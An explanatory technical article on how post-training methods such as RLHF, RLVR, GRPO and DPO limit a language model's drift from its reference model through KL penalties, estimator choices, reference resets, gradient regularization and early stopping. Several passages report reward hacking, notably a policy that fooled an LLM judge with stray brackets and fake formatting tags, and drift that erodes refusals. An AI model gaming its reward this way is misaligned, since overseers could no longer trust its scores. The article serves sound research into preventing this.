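# What keeps a language model close to its starting model in each post-training method

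## Reference models and the distance from them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π.

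Developers build a language model in two phases. Pretraining fits it to an enormous body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests, works through mathematics or operates software. Post-training comes in stages, each of which starts with a model that can already do a great deal. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an agent in traditional reinforcement learning starts from random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with abilities worth keeping, so training must be kept from changing it too much. Developers measure this change against a reference model, written π_ref, which is a frozen copy of an earlier version, usually the one the current stage started from.

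### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers written by people or other models. The loss is the negative log-probability of each answer, so training makes these answers more likely. The standard loss has no term involving the reference model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates its own answers and is trained to increase the reward model's score, usually minus a penalty for distance from a reference model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference model is often the SFT model.

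Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares a final number with the known solution, or runs tests on code, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some recipes keep the penalty from RLHF, but many drop it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It uses no separate reward model, and the model generates no new answers during training. The loss compares each answer's probability under the model with its probability under the reference model, and training increases this ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

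Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In the offline version, the student learns from text the teacher generated. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text, and the teacher scores each token using its own probabilities.

That last difference applies to all five methods. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the whole field by where the training text comes from. On-policy learning uses answers sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy learning uses answers from any other source. SFT and standard DPO are off-policy, and RLHF and RLVR are on-policy.

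### Why stay close at all

The oldest reason for keeping a policy near its reference model is that rewards are imperfect. A reward model is reliable, at best, on answers similar to those the annotators compared. A policy trained against it for long enough produces bad text that scores well, a failure known as overoptimization. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and too many special characters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that the reference model carries fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses, and that staying near it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model had data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty on distance from the reference model a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage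 a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward.

Post-training can also weaken abilities the model already had. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public language tests in an early RLHF project. Such losses, usually called forgetting, closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model in experiments that Lambert describes.

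A model can also lose safety behaviour this way. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including whether the models refused harmful requests and avoided flattering the user. The average absolute change in score was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. The RLVR was itself anchored with a KL term, so the gap does not show what RLVR would do without one. Under SFT, scores improved about as often as they worsened. Both count as drift, which here means a change in behaviour that the training was not meant to cause.

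Penalties that keep a model close to its reference model limit good changes as well as bad ones. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a KL penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right), but the model improved less on a mathematics benchmark than it did without the penalty. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to SFT, it also shrank some of the improvements.

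### Measuring the distance

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and the result depends on whose answers supply the average. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

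Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y ranges over all possible answers. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Both quantities are zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Training could produce either of these two models:

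| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that promotes C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Model that drops B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.19 |

For the model that promotes C, the reverse KL is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.15 − 0.14 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The forward KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37 nats.

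The two trained models are about equally far from the reference by reverse KL, but the one that drops B is three times as far as the other by forward KL. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the trained model gives it, so an answer that has nearly vanished adds little to the total. If B were the refusal of a harmful request, the model could lose almost all of its refusals at a reverse KL of 0.48. Moving B's remaining probability of 0.01 to A would raise the reverse KL only to 0.53 but make the forward KL infinite.

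Reverse KL imposes a severe penalty in the opposite case, when the trained model assigns high probability to something the reference model almost never produces. This penalty has no upper bound. *CARE-RFT* attributes the weaker gains in reasoning to this, since a new way of solving a problem may well begin with tokens that are improbable under the reference model.

A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so trainers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Reverse KL is convenient for reinforcement learning because the run already samples from the trained model. For each sampled answer, the trainer subtracts its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model. In the example, a sampled C contributes ln 5 = 1.61 and a sampled A contributes −0.51. The value for a single answer can be negative, and only the average over samples estimates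 the divergence.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that the KL divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A shift of 0.01 nats per token, which a reader would struggle to notice at any one word, therefore adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

The forward KL that textbooks say SFT minimises is measured from the training data to the model. Minimising it pulls the model towards the data, however far the data are from the reference model. From here on, forward and reverse KL refer to divergences between the model and the reference model unless the text says otherwise.

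### Four things that pass for "the KL constraint"

A penalty puts a price on distance. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where r is the reward and β the price per nat. Say C earns a reward of 1 and the other two answers nothing. Moving from the reference model to the model that promotes C lifts the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, and costs 0.51β. At β = 1 the move does not pay. Double the reward and it does. A penalty therefore puts no distance out of reach, and how far the policy travels depends on the scale of the reward as much as on β.

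A hard limit forbids any distance beyond a threshold ε, whatever the reward. With ε = 0.1, for example, it rules out the model that promotes C. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) states the problem in this form and recovers β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. This is why many papers treat the penalty and the limit as the same thing. But they are equivalent only for a fixed reward function. If the reward changes, the β that matched a given ε no longer matches it. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an earlier algorithm, TRPO, used a hard limit because of this same difficulty. It was hard to find a single β that worked across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

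TRPO's limit, however, applies to each single step, and so does the clipping that replaces it in PPO. Schulman and colleagues developed PPO, which became the standard algorithm for early RLHF. It compares the probability of each action before and after an update. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the reward favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. *OR Else* (2026) adds that clipping does not by itself enforce a formal KL limit even on a single step.

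Step limits exist to keep learning stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with clipping reached an average normalised score of 0.82, while the same method with no limit scored −0.39, worse than random. The policies in those tasks started out random, so there was no reason to keep them close to their starting point. Small steps can also add up to a large change. In the three-answer example, seven steps of under 0.01 nats each are enough to reach the model that promotes C, 0.51 nats away. This is possible because, for small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so each short step has a very small KL even when the total movement is large.

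A small learning rate, a short run, or training text that resembles what the model would have written anyway can also keep a model near its starting point, even when the objective has no term for closeness. These are constraints only in a loose sense, because no quantity in the procedure represents the distance.

Here, an explicit constraint is a term or rule that penalizes or forbids moving away from the reference model. Anything else that keeps the model close is implicit. A step limit is implicit because it limits distance from a recent version of the model being trained rather than from the reference model.

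### Four questions to ask of any limit

The reference model π_ref is not always the original model. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the penalty with a fixed reference policy, but gives the policy before the latest update as the typical choice. With that choice, the penalty limits the size of each update rather than the total distance from the original model. Some recipes change the reference during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically resetting the reference gave better results than a fixed reference with either a constant or a decreasing β. After a few resets, however, the penalty is a poor measure of the distance from the original model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents are dropping the penalty to a reference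 model and instead limiting drift from the policy that generated the training samples. The choice of reference matters for safety because staying close to a model that never learned to refuse does not preserve refusals.

The direction of the KL divergence determines whether the measured distance counts answers that the starting model gave and the trained model no longer gives. The unit also matters, because a KL that is small per token can be large when summed over a whole answer.

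Both formulas above apply to a single prompt, and a training run averages them over the prompts it uses. In a run on mathematics problems, the penalty measures only changes in the model's answers to mathematics problems. If the same updates alter how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon, the penalty does not include that change. The model may still stay close to the reference model on such requests, because one set of weights produces all its answers. In that case the constraint is implicit, a by-product of the explicit constraint on the training prompts.

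When the training signal pushes hard, how far the policy moves under a penalty depends on how high the reward can go. A checking program gives a reward of at most 1, so at the optimum the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts, is at most 1/β nats. With β = 0.05 that ceiling is 20 nats per answer, enough for a typical answer to be hundreds of millions of times more likely than it was under the reference model. A learned reward model may have no maximum score, so there may be no such ceiling. A hard limit holds however strong the signal is, while a step limit slows the movement without capping it. In plain SFT, another pass over the same data can move the model further, and no term in the loss pulls it back.

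## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF limits a model's distance from its starting model more explicitly than the other post-training methods do. Its penalised objective has an exact solution, so the end point of ideal training is known before the run begins.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

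Since r equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

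Take the three answers from the previous section, with a reward of 1 for C and nothing for A or B:

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The optimum preserves the reference model's odds between any two answers with equal reward, so A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 4 at every β. When rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the difference. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reward model scores an answer one point too low, the answer's odds are divided by the same factor, so a reward model that gives refusals low scores can make them much rarer despite the penalty.

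The trainer cannot compute π\* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Training instead moves the policy towards π\* in small steps, and many runs stop before reaching it. In the usual implementation with PPO, the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled answer. It then makes answers more likely if their reward after this subtraction is above average, and the rest less likely.

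For the model that promotes C (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) at β = 0.5, a sampled C receives a reward of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 after the penalty. A sampled A receives 0.26 and a sampled B 0.35, because both are less likely than they were in the reference model. The average is 0.24, so the next update lowers C's probability, which is above its optimum of 0.45. At the optimum, all three answers receive the same reward after the penalty, so the updates stop changing their probabilities.

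### Setting β

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this penalty to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β during training:

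$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. β keeps rising at each update until the policy returns to the target. When the policy is closer than the target, β falls, and the weaker penalty lets the policy move further away. The target is therefore the distance at which the policy is meant to settle, and the policy can exceed it until β has risen enough to bring it back.

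Many later recipes use a fixed β, which, unlike the controller, sets no target for the final distance from the starting model. The summarisation experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used candidate values from 0.03 to 0.10. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long NVIDIA run on mathematics, code and puzzles that used 0.0001. With a reward of at most 1, that value puts the 1/β ceiling from the previous section at 10,000 nats per answer, which rules out almost nothing. Values of β are not strictly comparable between recipes, because reward scales differ and some trainers average the penalty over tokens while others sum it.

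### From the formula to the code

The log-ratio that the previous section averaged over sampled answers is known as k1, and trainers also use two other estimators of the reverse KL. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer or token, the three are

$$k_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

For the model that promotes C they take these values:

| | A | B | C | Average over the model's answers |
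|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.51 | −0.69 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true reverse KL, but k3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample here, so it looks like the better choice. GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, uses k3. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

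An accurate estimate of the distance can still produce an incorrect update. The trainer needs the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights would increase the average distance fastest. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that this gradient has two parts, because changing the weights alters both the value attached to each answer and how often the model gives that answer. If the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and gets only the part due to frequency. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it gives only the part due to value.

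In each case the result is a weight on every sampled answer, and a higher weight pushes the answer's probability down harder. Only differences between weights matter, since probabilities must still add up to 1. For the model that promotes C, the weights are:

| Estimator and placement | A | B | C | What the update reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.51 | −0.69 | 1.61 | Reverse KL |
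| k2 in the loss | −0.51 | −0.69 | 1.61 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | −0.67 | −1.00 | 0.80 | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

k1 in the reward is the PPO arrangement, and it is correct because the part it leaves out averages to zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, proved that k2 in the loss gives the same expected update when the samples come from the current policy, even though k2 is a poor estimate of the distance itself.

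k1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference model's probability drops out when the trainer differentiates, and what remains is noise. A run configured this way has an explicit penalty in its settings, a β and a loaded reference model, and nothing that pulls the policy back.

k3 in the reward can push the wrong way. Take the model from the previous section that drops B (0.89, 0.01, 0.10). Its k3 for a sampled B is 40 − 1 − 3.7, or about 35, against 0.14 for A and 0 for C. The trainer subtracts this large charge from B's reward and so makes B rarer still, although the reference model gives B 40% of the time.

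GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which causes a different kind of error. The resulting weight is 1 − ρ, which is close to the correct −ln ρ only while the two models assign similar probabilities. For a token that has become 1,000 times more likely, the correct weight is 6.9 and GRPO's is just under 1. Liu and colleagues describe this as weakly restraining what the policy overuses and violently correcting what it has almost stopped producing. In the model that drops B, the weight on a sampled B is −39, while the correct value is −3.7.

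But the average update has a simple meaning. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that it is the gradient of the forward KL at each token, for contexts that the trained model generates. If each answer is a single token, the optimum under this penalty can be worked out too, and it is not π\*:

| | C, reverse KL | C, GRPO's form | B, reverse KL | B, GRPO's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
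| β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

At high β, GRPO's form of the penalty lets the policy move further towards the rewarded answer. At low β, it preserves alternatives, making B about 200 times more likely than under the written formula. The error helps if B is a refusal, but this protection depends on sampling. If the model gives B 1% of the time and the trainer draws 16 answers per group, about 85% of groups will not contain B, and the trainer will make a large correction when B does appear.

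In GRPO, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward also varies from prompt to prompt, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the KL term unchanged. Liu and colleagues give the example of four answers whose rewards alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Normalisation turns these into −0.87 and 0.87, widening the gap from 0.00002 to 1.73, so the penalty is in effect about 87,000 times weaker than β suggests. The effect is milder with pass-or-fail rewards. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time, so the same β restrains the policy about a fifth as strongly on the easier prompt. PPO-style trainers avoid this if they subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising the total.

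Trainers often update the model several times on one batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model. PPO corrects for this by reweighting each sample by how much its probability has changed, and this correction also applies to a KL penalty inside the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, implementations that put the penalty in the loss commonly omit the correction.

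### What happens in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports reinforcement learning on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trainer sampled five answers per problem, and β took the values 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results followed the analysis closely:

- k1 in the loss made training unstable for Qwen at the two larger values of β and for Llama at every value except 0.1. Where Qwen's training stayed stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty. With four updates per batch, Qwen's training collapsed at every β.
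- k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β.
- k3 in the loss was stable, and so was k1 in the reward.

Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the margin on the mathematics tests averaged 6% in relative terms for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training did not cover, the margins were 19% and 4%. Raising β lowered scores under both arrangements. In a further test with Qwen, using either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, produced higher scores than k3 in the loss alone.

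These results measure accuracy, and a more accurate model is not necessarily closer to the reference model. The paper also tracked forward KL for the Qwen runs. It stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from a penalty that acts on forward KL. So the setup with k3 in the loss was less accurate but still gave probability to more of the reference model's answers.

Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics prompts with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, drawing all samples from the current policy and setting β at 0.5. Average scores afterwards were:

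| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The row for k1 is close to the row for no penalty. k1 failed to constrain the 7B model, because late in training the policy suddenly moved further from the reference model than it did without a penalty. The penalties that work removed roughly half or more of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in general reasoning. k2 kept the 7B policy closer to the reference model than k3 did and made training steadier, but its scores were slightly lower on all four averages.

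The two papers disagree about whether the correct gradient gives better accuracy than GRPO's, and differences in their settings could explain this. In Liu and colleagues' runs at β = 0.5, the penalty dominated, so the tighter constraint scored lower. Their proof that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward also treats a whole answer as one action. A trainer that computes the k2 loss token by token leaves out how an early token affects the rest of the answer's drift from the starting model, whereas putting the penalty in the reward can include this effect. Neither paper shows that one arrangement is better at every penalty strength, but both show that a seemingly minor configuration choice can determine whether the same β pulls the model toward its starting point strongly, weakly or not at all.

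Published reports do not always make clear which KL penalty a model was trained with. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, used k2 in the loss, but the companion report, *Scaling Up RL*, gives the formula for k3.

A KL penalty can also stabilize training on stale samples, where it partly acts as a step limit. In large systems, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from an older policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this with a lag of up to ten updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss.

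### Moving the reference model

*Scaling Up RL*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports that in long runs with a fixed reference model, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. When they extended the first stage of training without these resets, scores on programming problems dropped sharply.

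The final recipe had eight stages and raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores by about 15 percentage points on mathematics and 14 on code. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the resets, because the researchers also changed the training data, reward, number of samples and length limit between stages.

The optimum of each round is the current reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), so after i rounds with a reset between them, the result is the original distribution multiplied by exp(ir/β). This is also the optimum of a single round with penalty β/i. In the three-answer example, one round at β = 1 raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.23, and a second raises it to 0.45, the same as one round at β = 0.5. After ten rounds it is above 0.999, so only the number of rounds limits the distance from the original model.

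*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a direct test in which resetting the reference model worked better than using a smaller β from the start, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and the training reward model learned from its choices. One run of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. Another had a fixed reference and β = 0.06, which gives the same optimum as five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets. After about five rounds, the training reward was similar in both runs, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher. Lowering β each round, to β/i in round i, closed only part of the gap.

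The improvement was large for some models and absent for others. These are the shares of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| With resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

According to the paper, the gradient is large early in each round and the reward climbs quickly. Later the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. In these experiments the reward model was also more accurate in such flat regions. A reset makes a policy from such a region the new anchor, while a falling β still pulls towards the original model. On this account, resets reduce overoptimization while allowing more distance from the original model, so the reward can be trustworthy even when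 that distance is not small.

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) use the reference model to correct the policy's answers instead of penalizing the policy's distance from that model. They prompt the reference model to change each answer as little as possible, then train the policy to reproduce the corrected version if it earns a higher reward. Coherent answers come back nearly unchanged, so the method intervenes mainly when the output degenerates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and code. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the distance from the reference model both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward eventually collapsed. With the refiner, the reward and the distance both kept rising.

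### Penalising the gradient instead

If flat regions keep the reward model accurate, a trainer can look for them directly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. At each update, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights a very small distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gives the direction in which the gradient grows, and the trainer steers the update away from that direction. The method uses no reference model, so any resulting closeness to the starting model is implicit by the definition used here.

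In tests on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the models' answers with reference answers. The search covered several penalty strengths for most methods and sizes:

| Share of answers preferred | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No constraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
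| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets were very effective on summaries, but here they made little difference and did some harm at the largest model size. Gradient regularization did best at all three sizes, but resets did slightly better when the 1.5B experiment was repeated with a more accurate reward model.

The contrast was sharper when another language model judged the answers to school mathematics problems. Without a constraint, the 1.5B policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. This comparison is less fair than the one on AlpacaFarm because the mathematics experiments reused regularization strengths from earlier work without a new search.

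The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers deserve similar rewards. Text is discrete, so the first assumption fails, and the second fits poorly when a mathematics problem has only one right answer. A reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region. Gradient regularization would then lead the policy into that region, and because it does not penalize distance from the reference model, nothing in the objective would pull the policy back.

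## Early stopping and best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from its reference model gradually, so a developer can also limit the distance by ending the run early. In an idealised setting, early stopping produces the same policies as a KL penalty, but with real language models the policies match only partly.

### The ideal case

Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable probability per answer, and the trainer knows every reward. At each step the trainer chooses the new policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. For a table, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) notes, this is the same as natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes and not by how much the weights change. Each step is the penalised problem of the previous section with the current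 policy as the reference and β = 1/η. It therefore multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales, which is how *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the update. As with reference resets, the factors multiply. Writing t for kη, the total step size after k steps, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

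This is the penalised optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 2 in the three-answer example gives C a probability of 0.45, as β = 0.5 did. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) proves a version for multi-step decisions, in which the policy at time t maximises reward minus 1/t times its KL divergence from the starting point.

Adding a penalty to this kind of training changes the speed but not the route. With very small steps and a penalty β, the exponent at time t is r(1 − e^(−βt))/β instead of tr. The probability of C then develops as follows:

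| Time t | No penalty | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.45 |

A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 4 in both runs, so the probability of C determines the whole policy. The penalised run passes through the same policies as the unpenalised run, but more slowly, and C's probability settles at 0.45. In the unpenalised run, it reaches 0.45 at t = 2 and moves past that value unless training stops.

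A similar result holds for linear regression, where the usual penalty is on the size of the weights. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) cites a proof that gradient descent stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the risk (expected error) of the solution with this penalty at strength 1/t.

### Where neural networks depart from it

The equivalence still holds when the model chooses one token at a time. If the table holds a probability for every possible next token after every possible beginning, each token's update depends on how much that token changes the expected reward. Over a complete answer, these changes add up to the answer's reward minus the average reward, so with small steps the answer's probability changes at the same rate as before.

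The type of gradient matters. Language models are trained with an ordinary gradient, usually rescaled by the optimiser, and in a tabular model this gradient pushes each answer in proportion to its current probability. In the three-answer example, when C reaches 0.45, A is at 0.29 and B at 0.26, whereas the penalised optimum with C at 0.45 has A at 0.31 and B at 0.24. The gap is small here, but an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million barely moves at first, however high its reward. Training also relies on sampled answers, so an answer that is never sampled gets no direct update.

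A neural network does not store a separate probability for each answer, so raising one probability shifts others. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) shows that for such a network even the natural gradient only approximates the ideal path, with an error that accumulates during the run. In a real run, sampling noise and shared weights cause some changes to the policy that do not increase the reward. A penalty pulls the policy back from these changes if they show up on the training prompts, while early stopping keeps whatever has accumulated by that point.

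### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two kinds of limit directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The summarisation test in the previous section followed their design, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

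The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b for constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL.

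Gao and colleagues used PPO with no KL penalty for most of their reinforcement learning. They varied the penalty in one set of runs, where the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. In those runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but on the same curve of gold score against distance. Gao and colleagues compared this effect to early stopping.

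Unlike in the ideal case, the proxy score at the same KL was higher with a penalty, although the gold score was no better. One plausible reason is that the penalty removed changes to the policy that did not raise the proxy score, so more of the KL came from changes that exploited the proxy's errors. A developer who could see only the proxy score would think the penalised run was better than it was. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

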